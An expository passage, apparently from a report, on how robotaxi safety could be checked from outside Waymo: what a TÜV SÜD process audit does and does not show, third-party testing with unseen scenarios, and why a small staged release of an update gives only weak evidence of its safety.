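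In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the program met industry guidance and an international standard. This is useful evidence that Waymo follows a sound process. But Waymo does not report that the auditors tested the cars or recalculated their crash risk, so the audit doesn't independently show that the cars are safe.

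In a stronger review, outsiders would see the data behind the main claims and choose some of the tests. Liu and colleagues argue for third-party testing because companies' published descriptions leave out most details of their tests. Reviewers could use scenarios that the developer hasn't seen, which would make it harder to tune the software to pass. They would also need to be free to publish an unfavorable result.

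Staged release provides another check and limits the harm if everyone has missed a problem. Suppose a faulty update makes injury crashes five times as common. At Waymo's pace of nearly 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet would have about 13 injury crashes in the first week. If only 5 percent of the cars received the update, those cars would probably have one or none.

However, those cars would also have about an even chance of getting through the week without an injury crash, so a first stage without one is weak evidence that the update is safe. Before expanding the release, the company would need to watch for signs of trouble that occur more often than injury crashes, such as near misses and traffic violations, and check what conditions the cars had driven in. For the taxi in rain, a dry week should not count toward the next stage, however many miles the cars drive.
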